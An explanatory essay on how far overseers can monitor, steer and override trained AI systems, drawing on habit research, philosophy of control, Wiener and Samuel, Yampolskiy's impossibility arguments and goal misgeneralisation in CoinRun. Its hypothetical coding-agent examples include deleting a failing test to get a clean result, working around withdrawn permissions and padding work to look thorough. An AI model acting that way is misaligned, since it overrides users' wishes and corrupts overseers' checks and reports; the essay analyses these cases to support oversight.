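# How far trained AI systems can be monitored, steered and overridden, and what human habit shows about it

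## Trained behaviour, automatic behaviour and three kinds of control

A trained system is a machine whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters adjusted using data or rewards, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Chatbots, image classifiers and AI programs that write software are all trained systems. The person or organisation in charge of such a system is its overseer, who needs to know how well they can watch what it does, redirect it while it works, and stop it.

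People also acquire behaviour by repetition, carry it out without thinking, and sometimes fail to stop it when they want to. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, and their tests and vocabulary apply to machines only partly, because a person trying to restrain a bad habit is working on their own behaviour, while an overseer is working on a separate system.

### From a written rule to a trained policy

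A thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below a threshold somebody chose, say 19 degrees. Because this rule is written down, anyone can read it to find out what happens at 17 degrees, and can change the threshold knowing that nothing else will change.

A trained system has a policy, in the technical sense of a mapping from inputs to outputs or to the probabilities of outputs. A trained policy has no single line that corresponds to a rule such as "below 19, switch on". The mapping is stored in the weights, the parameters that training sets, and a large language model has billions of them or more. The input is the context, which is the text or other material the system currently has before it, including the user's request, any files it has opened and its own earlier output. The model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token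 (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the computation again.

The weights usually get their values in stages. In pretraining, engineers start with random weights and an enormous body of text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the average error over a batch of text and η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well. It learns regularities that nobody told it, such as how a French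 adjective agrees with its noun or how a Python function opens, because weights that capture them produce smaller errors and the small steps lead towards such weights.

Fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. A pretrained model may well continue a question with another question, but after fine-tuning it tends to answer.

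In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts without an example answer to copy. It receives a score for each attempt from human raters, from another model trained to imitate those raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Developers decide what earns a high score but not how the system achieves it, so if deleting a failing test scores as well as fixing the bug, training will strengthen deletion just as readily.

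Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, with a reward signal that made the events leading up to it more likely to recur. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher or some other criterion, and he thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. An overseer who sees a good score therefore knows that training has found one of these solutions, but not which one. Turing himself concluded that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil does.

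Turing also answered an objection that still comes up, that a machine's rules cannot change because they must describe everything it will ever do. He replied that the rules by which the machine learns stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. Similarly, engineers today write the training algorithm and the layout of the network and can explain both, but they do not write the weights or the behaviour that depends on them.

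Turing noted a further limit of reward. A teacher with no other means of communication can convey no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. He therefore suggested using reward to teach the machine to obey orders in a language, and giving the orders through a separate channel. Present-day assistants fit that description fairly well. Training alters the weights until the system tends to follow instructions, which are then given through the context. An instruction can be as short as a sentence and takes effect at once, but how well it works depends on the training, and it lasts only as long as the context does.

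### One agent and one folder

An agent is a trained system that acts over several steps, and its earlier actions affect its later inputs. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to modernise an old software project. The agent lists the files, edits some, runs the tests, reads the results and carries on. Halfway through, the user remembers that another team depends on the billing folder and tells the agent to leave it alone.

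Monitoring means finding out what a system is doing, and why, in time to act on it. The user needs to know whether the agent has already edited the billing folder, whether its next command will do so, and whether its current plan still includes the folder. The user can check the first in a log. The next command is harder to judge, since an instruction to rename a function throughout the project will change files in the folder without mentioning it. If the user doesn't open the log until the next morning, it is too late to act, and even a complete log is then only a record.

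Steering means changing what a system does while it keeps working. The typed message is steering by instruction, which adds to the agent's context without changing its weights. An overseer can also steer by retraining the system or editing its internal workings. The message succeeds if the agent stays out of the billing folder and modernises everything else. It fails if the agent ignores it, abandons the whole job, or complies for ten steps and then returns to the folder once the message has dropped out of its context.

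Overriding means replacing the response the system would have produced with another, or with none. The user might withdraw the agent's permission to write to the folder, add a filter that blocks certain commands before they reach the computer, or shut the process down. Typing "stop" is weaker than an enforced halt, which cuts off the system's computing or access regardless of how it responds. A typed request works only if the system complies, and that depends on the training the user may have begun to doubt.

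Having one of these powers does not make up for lacking another. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he receives no signal of his body's position. A user who can switch off an agent but has no idea what it is doing has the same trouble, and will press the switch too late or for no reason.

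### What psychologists mean by "automatic"

The classic distinction between automatic and controlled processing comes from a pair of articles that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977. The second, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), summarises the basic task. Before each trial, a participant saw between one and four characters to look for. Twenty displays then followed in rapid succession, each with up to four characters, and the participant had to report a target if one appeared. In one condition the characters' roles were consistent, so a target on one trial was never a distractor on another. In the other condition the roles varied, so a D might be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

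When the roles varied, performance fell sharply as the number of characters to compare went up, but it hardly changed when the roles were consistent. The two psychologists inferred that different processes were at work, which they called controlled search and automatic detection. Controlled search demands attention, usually checks items one after another, and is easy to set up, alter or reverse. Automatic detection develops with consistent practice, handles items in parallel and takes attention only when a target appears, but is difficult to alter, ignore or suppress once learned.

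A follow-up experiment shows how difficult this is. The original targets had been digits among letters, categories that everyone already knows, so Shiffrin and Schneider used only consonants, with targets from one half of the alphabet and distractors from the other. Over 1,500 trials, four new participants went from detecting just over 50% of targets to about 90%. After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two sets. The participants were told about the swap and had every reason to follow the new rule, but their detection rate dropped well below where they had started as beginners. They had first reached 90% after about 900 trials, and now needed about 2,100 to get back there. The effect was large, but four people and one laboratory task are thin evidence for a general law, and Shiffrin and Schneider themselves wondered whether variations of the task would give the same result.

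In 1994 the social psychologist John Bargh gave the term "automatic" the four-part form that many psychologists now use. The four features are:

- awareness: the person may not notice the process;
- intention: the person may not have meant to start it;
- efficiency: it takes little attention or effort;
- control: the person may be unable to stop or change it once it is going.

A process can have some of these features and lack the rest. The participants in the letter task meant to look for the letters and knew that they were doing it. Practice reduced the effort, and after about 600 trials they reported that they no longer rehearsed the targets. The experimenters found out how hard the response was to stop only when they gave participants a reason to stop it. In *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) argues against the view that all the features always occur together. She advises researchers to specify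 which features they mean whenever they call a process automatic.

Moors also defines control. Someone controls a process when they have a goal for it, the goal is met, and it is met because they had it. The goal may be to engage in a process, which is what people ordinarily mean by intention, or to prevent, change or interrupt one. On this account, Bargh's "intention" is control over starting a process and his "control" is control over stopping it, and having one is no evidence of having the other. The user of the coding agent started it on purpose, but that doesn't show that the user can keep it out of a folder.

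### Habit and skill

James collected everyday cases in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). People take out their own latchkey on a friend's doorstep. Very absent-minded people go upstairs to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. James explained such behaviour as a chain of movements. Someone learning a sequence has to deliberately choose each correct movement over wrong alternatives. After enough practice, the sensation produced by one movement sets off the next, and the person only has to will the sequence to start.

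An agent loosely resembles James's chain, in which each movement depends only on the one just finished. Each of the agent's outputs becomes part of the input for the next, but the language model computes every step from its whole context, including any new instruction about a folder.

Habit and skill both involve practice and some automaticity, so the two terms need to be distinguished. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on habitual action, start by defining habits as dispositions to produce a well-practised behaviour when familiar cues appear. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had distinguished habit from skill by flexibility. On his account, drill produces a habit, which is performed the same way every time, while a skill adapts. Bermúdez and Felletti find this too crude, because reaching for a coffee cup is habitual and the hand still adjusts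 to the cup's position. They prefer Christos Douskos's proposal that a habit is a tendency to respond to a familiar circumstance in one practised way, while a skill is a capacity to respond to a range of circumstances in ways that serve the agent's goals. As an example of a habit misfiring, they describe Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who got off the plane and marched away in perfect formation.

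Here, a habit is a learned response that a cue triggers and that continues even when nobody wants its outcome any more. A skill is a practised, partly automatic ability that adjusts to the current purpose. The two can look the same while conditions match those in training. A coding agent that reformats every file it opens may be serving the user's purpose or just responding to untidy files. If it still reformats them when the purpose no longer calls for it, it is responding to the cue. Psychologists test for this difference by making the outcome worthless after the subject has learned the action, a method called outcome devaluation.

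### Control from within and control from outside

Nearly all this research on habit concerns self-control, where the person with the habit is also the one trying to check it. An overseer controls an AI system from outside, and either kind of control can exist without the other.

Moors writes about people and their own mental processes, but her definition of control applies equally well to an overseer's goal and a machine's process. The overseer has control if they want the agent to leave the billing folder alone, and the agent leaves it alone because the overseer wanted it to. If the agent was never going to open the folder, the instruction had no effect, and the agent's leaving it alone is no evidence that the next instruction will work.

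A thermostat has no self-control, but its owner can control it almost perfectly. James tells a story, which he calls credible though perhaps untrue, about a discharged veteran carrying his dinner home. A practical joker shouted "Attention!", and the man dropped his hands to his sides, losing his mutton and potatoes in the gutter. Drill had left him with little self-control over this response and had given a great deal of outside control to anyone who knew the word, officer or not. An overseer who trains a system to respond reliably to a cue should likewise expect that anyone who can supply the cue can trigger the response.

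The opposite case is more troubling. An agent that holds to a goal over hundreds of steps, notices its own mistakes and finds a way round obstacles has excellent self-control by the standards psychologists apply to people. The user wants it to find another way when a command fails because of a typing error, but the same persistence works against the user when the command fails because the user has withdrawn the agent's permission.

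The human experiments are limited as evidence about AI systems because a participant in a reversal experiment is trying to follow the experimenter's instructions despite an old response. When an AI system disregards an instruction, an old response may likewise have overridden a tendency to comply, or training may have produced hardly any such tendency. These two cases look the same from the outside but need different remedies. Philosophers disagree about what must be true inside a person for automatic behaviour to count as controlled by that person. An overseer can leave much of that question unsettled, because outside control depends on whether the overseer's wishes change what happens.

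James also writes that the sensations guiding a habitual movement normally go unnoticed, but they "immediately call out attention if they go wrong". A violinist, for example, feels the bow slipping. People overseeing an AI system, such as a coding agent, get no such warning unless somebody has built an alarm.

### The quarrel between Wiener and Samuel

James was mostly positive about automatic behaviour. He urged his readers to hand over as much of daily life as they could to "the effortless custody of automatism", so that their higher powers would be free for better work. The case for delegating work to machines is similar, but by 1960 Wiener thought such delegation needed a warning.

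Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weight it gave to various features of the position based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers. He conceded that people might in principle be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they might do so too late. A driver who sees a wall and brakes may already have hit it, and human criticism of a fast machine may likewise come long after it could have helped. He concluded that if we use a machine we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started it, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

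Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. His position softened little in later writing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed, in contrast with the one from 1960.

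Samuel's reply described his own machine fairly. His checkers program could change how much each feature of the board counted, but it chose among features that people had given it. A modern network gets no such list, and its programmers mostly specify rules for how it learns. Denying that machines have a will also doesn't answer Wiener's point about time. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

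## When automatic behaviour counts as controlled

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have halted production at any time in the six months when he was ruining himself, but he had no idea anything was wrong. Whether he was in control depends on what control requires. Philosophers have proposed several answers, mostly while thinking about people who act without paying attention to what they are doing. Anyone assessing an AI system has to choose a standard before testing it, because the same behaviour can meet one standard and fail another.

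### Being able to step in

Philosophers often explain an action by its cause. On this view, a woman raises her arm if her intention to raise it makes the arm go up. Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), argued that the right cause isn't enough. He imagined a man at a party who means to spill his drink as a signal to his fellow robbers. The plan makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the drink spills. His intention caused the spill, but he wasn't guiding his hand.

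For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when adjustments would bring it back on course if something interfered with it. For it to be an action, the person must also be the one guiding it. Carter retells two of Frankfurt's examples. Pupils widen as the light fades, which is purposive although nobody guides their own pupils. A driver coasts downhill under gravity alone, satisfied with his speed and direction, and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to brake or steer.

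Ezio Di Nucci extended this idea to habit in *Mindlessness* (2013). A driver on a familiar road may change gear without thinking about the gear lever. Philosophers who explain actions by their mental causes must then find an intention that the driver doesn't seem to have, whereas Di Nucci requires only that the driver be able to intervene if something goes wrong. This standard is also convenient for overseers of AI agents, who can't approve every step an agent takes but might be able to interrupt any of them. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds the existing versions of the theory problematic and favours Frankfurt's other claim, that actions and mere bodily movements are inherently different. Overseers don't need to settle that dispute, because controlling a machine doesn't require deciding whether its behaviour counts as action.

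A more serious difficulty is that people may not notice what they are doing. In *Force of Habit*, Romdenh-Romluc describes setting off by bicycle to meet a friend for a picnic, starting to daydream, and turning left along her usual route to work. Once she realises, she just stops, without having to do anything to make herself stop. She concludes that she had direct control over her cycling all along, and adds that if she had knocked over a child on the way, people could rightly have blamed her.

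That seems right about blame, but it would not have helped the child. Romdenh-Romluc's cyclist could have stopped at any time, but while she daydreamed nothing was going to make her do it. "Able to intervene" can mean that she would succeed if she tried, or that she would notice the need, try, and succeed. Until she notices where she is, she meets only the first, weaker condition. That may be enough to hold someone responsible, but an overseer who wants to prevent damage needs to meet the stronger one.

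An overseer can correct only the errors they notice. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer notices 60% of an agent's errors and the stop command works 99% of the time. The overseer then corrects 0.60 × 0.99, or about 59%, of the errors. A perfect stop command would raise that to 60%, while noticing 90% of the errors would raise it to 89%. A team that keeps improving the stop command while nobody reads the logs is neglecting the step that most limits how many errors it can correct.

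A person must also notice early enough to intervene. GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, lists ways the human "in the loop" may lack meaningful command: the person may not understand the plan, may receive more requests than anyone could examine, may be too slow, or may get a choice only after the important action has begun. This list is opinion rather than measurement, but an assessor can check each item.

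Someone else may also have disabled the controls. In a 1969 thought experiment, Frankfurt described a man who does something entirely by his own choice, unaware that a hidden meddler would have forced him to do it had he wavered. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of guidance, and that a philosopher must therefore give up one or the other. Either way, an overseer whose off switch somebody has disconnected will feel just as much in charge as before, and will find out only by trying the switch.

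None of this makes delegation a mistake. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) describes how people introduce technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it is taking control away. With anti-lock brakes, a mild case, the driver gives up deciding how hard to brake each wheel and in return can steer during an emergency stop. On the guidance view, the question of whether the driver has gained or lost control has no good answer, because it treats the braking as one thing that the driver either guides or doesn't.

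### Controlling some features of an action

Wayne Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* rejects the assumption that automatic behaviour can't be controlled. Wu starts with three claims that each seem plausible: much of what people do is automatic, action requires control, and whatever is automatic isn't controlled. Together they threaten to rule out action entirely. He develops this threat from Galen Strawson's view that someone imagining a pink elephant can only specify the elephant and wait for the image to appear, much as a thrower can't control a dart after releasing it. Wu points out that, by the same reasoning, reaching for a glass wouldn't be an action either, since nobody chooses the angle of each joint.

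Many psychologists avoid the conflict by dropping the third claim. Wu keeps all three and denies that a whole action must be either automatic or controlled. In his short account on The Brains Blog, *On Automaticity and Control*, an agent controls a feature of a process exactly when the process has that feature because the agent intended it to. Every other feature is automatic. A process with no controlled features is fully automatic.

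If a practised tennis player intends to serve wide with slice, and the ball goes where she meant it to, she controls its direction and spin, as well as the fact that she is serving. The exact height of the toss, the angle of her elbow and the order in which her muscles contract are automatic, because she has no intention about them. An automatic feature can become controlled, and later automatic again. If her coach tells her to toss the ball ten centimetres further forward, she controls the position of the toss for the afternoon, until she stops thinking about it. If she aims down the middle but the ball swerves out and clips the sideline for an ace, she controlled the serving but not the placement.

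A coding agent's commit, a saved set of changes to a project's files, divides in a similar way if we substitute the overseer's intention for the player's. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix how a program reads dates and to leave the billing folder alone. The commit fixes the date reading, leaves the folder untouched, renames two variables, adds an outside software library and deletes a test that kept failing.

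A user asks a coding agent to repair some code and stay out of a folder. The agent does both, but it also picks variable names and a library, and deletes a test. The user controls the repair if the agent made it because of the request. To find out whether the instruction also kept the agent out of the folder, the user would have to run the job several times with and without that instruction. The variable names, the library and the deleted test are automatic with respect to the user, because the agent's training and the rest of its context determined them.

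The user probably cares a lot about the deleted test but not about the variable names. Wu's definition puts both in the same class, since he wrote it to explain agency, not to rank risks. An assessor therefore has to write down which features matter before looking at the commit. This takes extra work, but it replaces "is this agent under control?" with smaller, testable questions. It also makes a long list of unsettled features less alarming, since Wu expects most features of an ordinary intentional action to be automatic.

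In the discussion under Wu's post, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd says that a skilled performer seems to have more control than a beginner partly because so much has become automatic, yet on Wu's definition the performer loses control of each feature that practice makes automatic. Wu replies that his piano teacher taught him to practise so that he could play a piece in whatever way he wanted. A pianist who has to think about each finger can't choose to bring out one voice of a fugue, so giving up control of the fingering lets the pianist control a new feature. Ellen Fridland, also a philosopher, prefers to call the trained lower-level processes controlled too, because they respond sensibly to changing conditions. Wu grants that people apply the word "control" to many things.

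Wu's narrower use of "control" is safer for an overseer. An agent that finds a library missing and installs a substitute has responded sensibly to changed conditions, which may count as control on Fridland's account. But the agent was not responding to the user, who might have had a licensing reason to refuse the substitute.

### Skill, habit and places to intervene

Like Shepherd, Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021), in *Beyond automaticity*, examine how automatic processes and deliberate control work together in an expert. They treat this interplay as the hallmark of skill and say that habit is rigid because it lacks it. A skilled player adjusts to small sensory differences, such as the spin on the ball. They quote Rafael Nadal saying that after millions of balls, no shot is ever identical to another. A skilled player also reads the situation as a whole, and her movements remain sensitive to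 her strategy. If Nadal finds mid-match that his opponent defends well from the baseline, he can start drawing the opponent to the net.

Pacherie and Mylopoulos's best example is the feint, in which a player prepares an attacking forehand and at the last moment turns it into a drop shot. If practice had chained the movements together, as in James's account of habit, the forehand would run to its end once started. Pacherie and Mylopoulos propose that an expert instead stores the stroke as groups of movements nested within larger groups, so that A-B-C and D-E-F are units of their own within the whole. She can intervene between groups and replace what comes next. When she doesn't, default settings carry the stroke through automatically.

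They find support in a study of ballet dancers by Bläsing and colleagues (2009), who split a jump called the pas assemblé into nine parts and asked dancers which parts belonged together. The experts' answers formed a hierarchy that matched the jump's preparation, flight and landing, and varied little from dancer to dancer. The amateurs' answers were less organised, and the novices' had almost no hierarchy. The study is evidence about how dancers represent a movement, but it doesn't directly show that the hierarchy lets them interrupt one.

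Behaviour can also be flexible in its details while the overall routine is habitual. Pacherie and Mylopoulos borrow an example from Cushman and Morris (2015) of an experienced journalist who habitually follows the leads, interviews the sources and dodges the editors, but plans each interview afresh because what works on a pop star may not work on the Pope. An overseer could easily misread a coding agent with this profile. The agent writes new, well-fitted code for each problem, which looks like skill, but it may run through the same sequence of edit, test and commit whether or not the user wanted anything committed. The variety in its code is not evidence that it will adapt that sequence when it needs to.

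The main limit of this standard, for outside control, is that it doesn't specify whose strategy the behaviour must follow. Nadal's flexibility helps him carry out his own strategy, and would not help a coach he had decided to ignore. Similarly, an AI agent's skill at getting round obstacles helps it carry out whatever strategy it is following, which may not be its operator's.

### Human reasons and a responsible person

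In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to have control over an autonomous system, using autonomous weapons as their main example. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects.

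This account has an advantage over the coasting driver example, because a system can be too fast for anyone to interrupt and still meet both conditions. It also explains what is wrong when an operator presses "approve" on targets he has no means of judging. The outcome doesn't track anyone's reasons for distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and the operator doesn't understand the system well enough for the outcome to be traced to him.

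An agent that deletes a test to get a clean result fails the tracking condition, because it responds to the result and not to people's reason for keeping tests, which is to find faults. To apply the tracing condition, the assessor asks who gave the agent permission to delete files and whether that person knew the agent might use it this way.

The user, the user's employer and the company that trained the model may want different things, and the two conditions don't determine whose reasons the system should track. Tracking reasons is also different from being open to correction. A system could respond to all the right reasons today but leave nobody able to change it when those reasons change. Such a system might meet this standard, and an overseer would still be wise to refuse it.

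Tracing runs into a further problem with learning machines, which Andreas Matthias described in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). When an ordinary machine does harm, people blame the operator who misused it or the manufacturer who built it badly, because each had control over what it did. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can act in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming either would then be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover some harms.

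A dog owner can't predict everything the dog will do but is still responsible for letting it loose in a playground. Responsibility for taking a risk requires knowing roughly what sort of harm might follow, not exactly what will happen or when. So Matthias's gap is narrower than it first appears, though it remains where a machine does something of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Many current AI models also differ from his example because their weights stay fixed between releases. The developer can therefore test the same system that customers will use, though not in every context they will supply.

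### The argument that full control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the search for a way to control sufficiently advanced AI is hopeless. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he sorts control into four kinds, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control:** the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
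- **Implicit control:** it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

In Wu's terms, the passenger settles fewer features of the journey at each step, and under delegated control settles none.

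Yampolskiy claims to prove that no kind of control can be both complete and completely safe. He argues against explicit control with the paradoxical order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys it has to disobey, and one that disobeys it has also failed to follow an order, so no machine can obey every possible order.

The reasoning is sound but rules out very little. A perfectly loyal butler couldn't follow the order either, and nobody would say his employer had lost control of him. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede most of this in their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). They list the result as proven "under degenerate conditions", note that it applies equally to humans and even to controlling oneself, and call for more research on the other three kinds of control. Yampolskiy's original argument against those three is less rigorous. He argues that a machine serving what a wiser humanity would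 want serves somebody other than the people now alive, and he describes implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

His argument from undecidability is more substantial. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. Yampolskiy quotes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues about harm. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would hurt people. For any harmless program *T* and input *I*, we could then build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program hurts people exactly when *T* finishes, so running Harm on it would reveal whether *T* finishes on *I*. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every *T* and *I*, so Harm can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result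 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem rules out a general procedure that can verify every program, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular one. Yampolskiy himself calls a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable. A checker can also avoid this limit by sometimes returning "don't know". If engineers run only the programs it passes, they will reject some harmless ones but never run one it has wrongly called safe.

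For a language model, the number of possible contexts is often a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. One pass through fixed weights always finishes, and the number of contexts is finite, so in principle someone could check them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> contexts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check in practice. An agent that can run programs and store notes without limit is closer to the case in the theorem. Capping its steps and memory makes the problem finite again, but still far too large to check by brute force.

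Yampolskiy accepts that designers needn't deal with arbitrary programs, since they can build one with the properties they want, but he argues that in practice they won't. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop. Even if each of those 100 were ten times as productive as anyone else, he estimates, the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI would be about 9%, leaving a 91% chance of an arbitrary one. But workshop attendance is a poor measure of how companies build their systems, and a careless engineer's program is still not arbitrary in the sense relevant to Rice's theorem. A better argument is that nobody writes the weights of a trained network, so its makers are partly in the position of people examining something they found. That makes verification hard for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

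Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) describes a chapter in which Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology there, argues that meaningful human oversight of AI systems is achievable. She and Yampolskiy could both be right. He asks for certainty about the hardest case he can define, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a less capable system that balances autonomy and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He dismisses partial control because one failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to recover. That argument depends on the stakes, so it applies much less to a coding agent whose worst commit the user can undo from a backup, provided that the agent can't reach the backup too.

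## Testing whether a system acts from habit or for a goal

A user who undoes an agent's bad commit still has to keep the agent from repeating it, and the best way to do that depends on why the agent made it. For example, an agent might reformat every file it opens. If it does this to help the user, it should stop when it learns that another program will overwrite its formatting. If it is only responding to untidy text, it will keep reformatting anyway, and the user will have to forbid the action, block it or have the agent retrained. An overseer should find out early which it is, because this determines whether explaining consequences to the agent is worth the effort.

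A goal-directed agent may still disobey. If it reformats files to make its own work look thorough, telling it that the user has no use for tidy files won't stop it. It would respond to information about its goal, but the overseer may not know what that goal is.

### Spoiling a rat's food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard test, outcome devaluation, for rats in the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual version. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them in its home cage, or by following a meal of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, where it can press freely but gets no food.

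The experimenter withholds the food because, if pressing still produced pellets, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and the test would measure that new learning. Without food, a rat can cut back selectively only by combining two things it already knows: the lever produces pellets, and it no longer wants them.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the devalued food. The movement is the same, but it has changed from a goal-directed action into a habit, and nobody could have seen the change by watching the training.

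### Cached and planned values

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) explained this change by distinguishing two ways to work out what an action is worth. One is to look up a cached value, a single stored number that summarises how much reward the action has brought so far. The other is to use a planner, which calculates the value afresh each time from what the action leads to and what that result is worth now.

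Suppose that after each press the cached value *V* becomes *V* + 0.1(*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 if a pellet arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If *V* starts at zero, it is 0.1 after one rewarded press, 0.19 after two and 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> after *n*. After 50 rewarded presses it is about 0.995. A planner with the same experience has learned that a press yields a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1.

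Now the experimenter makes pellets worthless in the home cage. The planner's next calculation is 1 × 0, so its value for pressing drops to 0 at once. The cached value stays at 0.995 because only a press can change it, and the rat hasn't pressed since. Each unrewarded press then multiplies the cached value by 0.9, so it first falls below half on the seventh press, to 0.476.

The test has to be short because any rat will eventually stop pressing if no food comes, even one that relies on a cached value or still wants the pellets. Experimenters compare early presses with presses for a food the rat still wants.

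Using a cached value takes less computation than planning, which may be why brains store such values. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs both a planning system and a caching system, and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, the cached value is based on few rewards, so the planner usually controls behaviour. Later, the cached value is based on many more rewards, while the planner still introduces errors whenever it chains predictions together. The caching system then takes control of lever pressing, as it seems to in overtrained rats.

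Nobody has shown that a language model stores values like these. The rat also keeps learning, which is why it corrects itself after seven wasted presses, while many deployed models have fixed weights. An overseer of such a model can't expect a trained response to weaken, however often it proves pointless. Only the context changes during use, so the model has to use the evidence of wasted steps there to correct itself.

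### Five failures to produce habits in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to repeat the rat result in people. When de Wit and colleagues wrote their report, only one published experiment had done it. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained people to press keys for two snacks, then fed each person one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The 15 people with three days' training then adjusted their key presses less than the 16 with one day's training.

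De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to train habits in people. Two experiments used unpleasant events that participants could avoid, one used a computer task in which some rewards lost their value, and two were attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students wore electrodes on both wrists. A white rectangle on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could cancel by pressing the left pedal, and likewise on the right. A rectangle in the middle meant no shock. One group had two practice trials with each rectangle and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the student they had done so, and ran nine trials without any shocks. A student who had formed a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

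More practice did not produce stronger habits in any of the five experiments. Each group had at least 24 people, more than Tricomi's groups, so small samples are not an obvious explanation. Too little practice might explain the result, since 33 pedal presses is few compared with the thousands of letter searches in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment. But the last two experiments used Tricomi's own task, and more practice did not strengthen habits there either.

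People clearly have habits, so the problem may be the test. Telling someone that a shock is no longer coming invites them to think about what they are doing, which could suppress a weak habit. In another test, contingency degradation, the experimenter changes what the action does, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

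The five failures also affect how to interpret a positive result. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for worthless outcomes, and some researchers had taken this as a sign of unusually strong habits. But weak goal-directed control could also explain it, for instance if a person never properly learned which response produced which outcome. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour this explanation. For an overseer, this means that an agent can fail a devaluation test without having a strong habit, and that long training alone is poor evidence that it has one.

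### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a related problem in an AI agent they had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran straight past it to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but it used them for something other than what the designers had rewarded.

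The reward was correct, but in every training level "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same score, so the score couldn't favour either goal. This is a small example of Turing's point that many solutions may satisfy the teacher.

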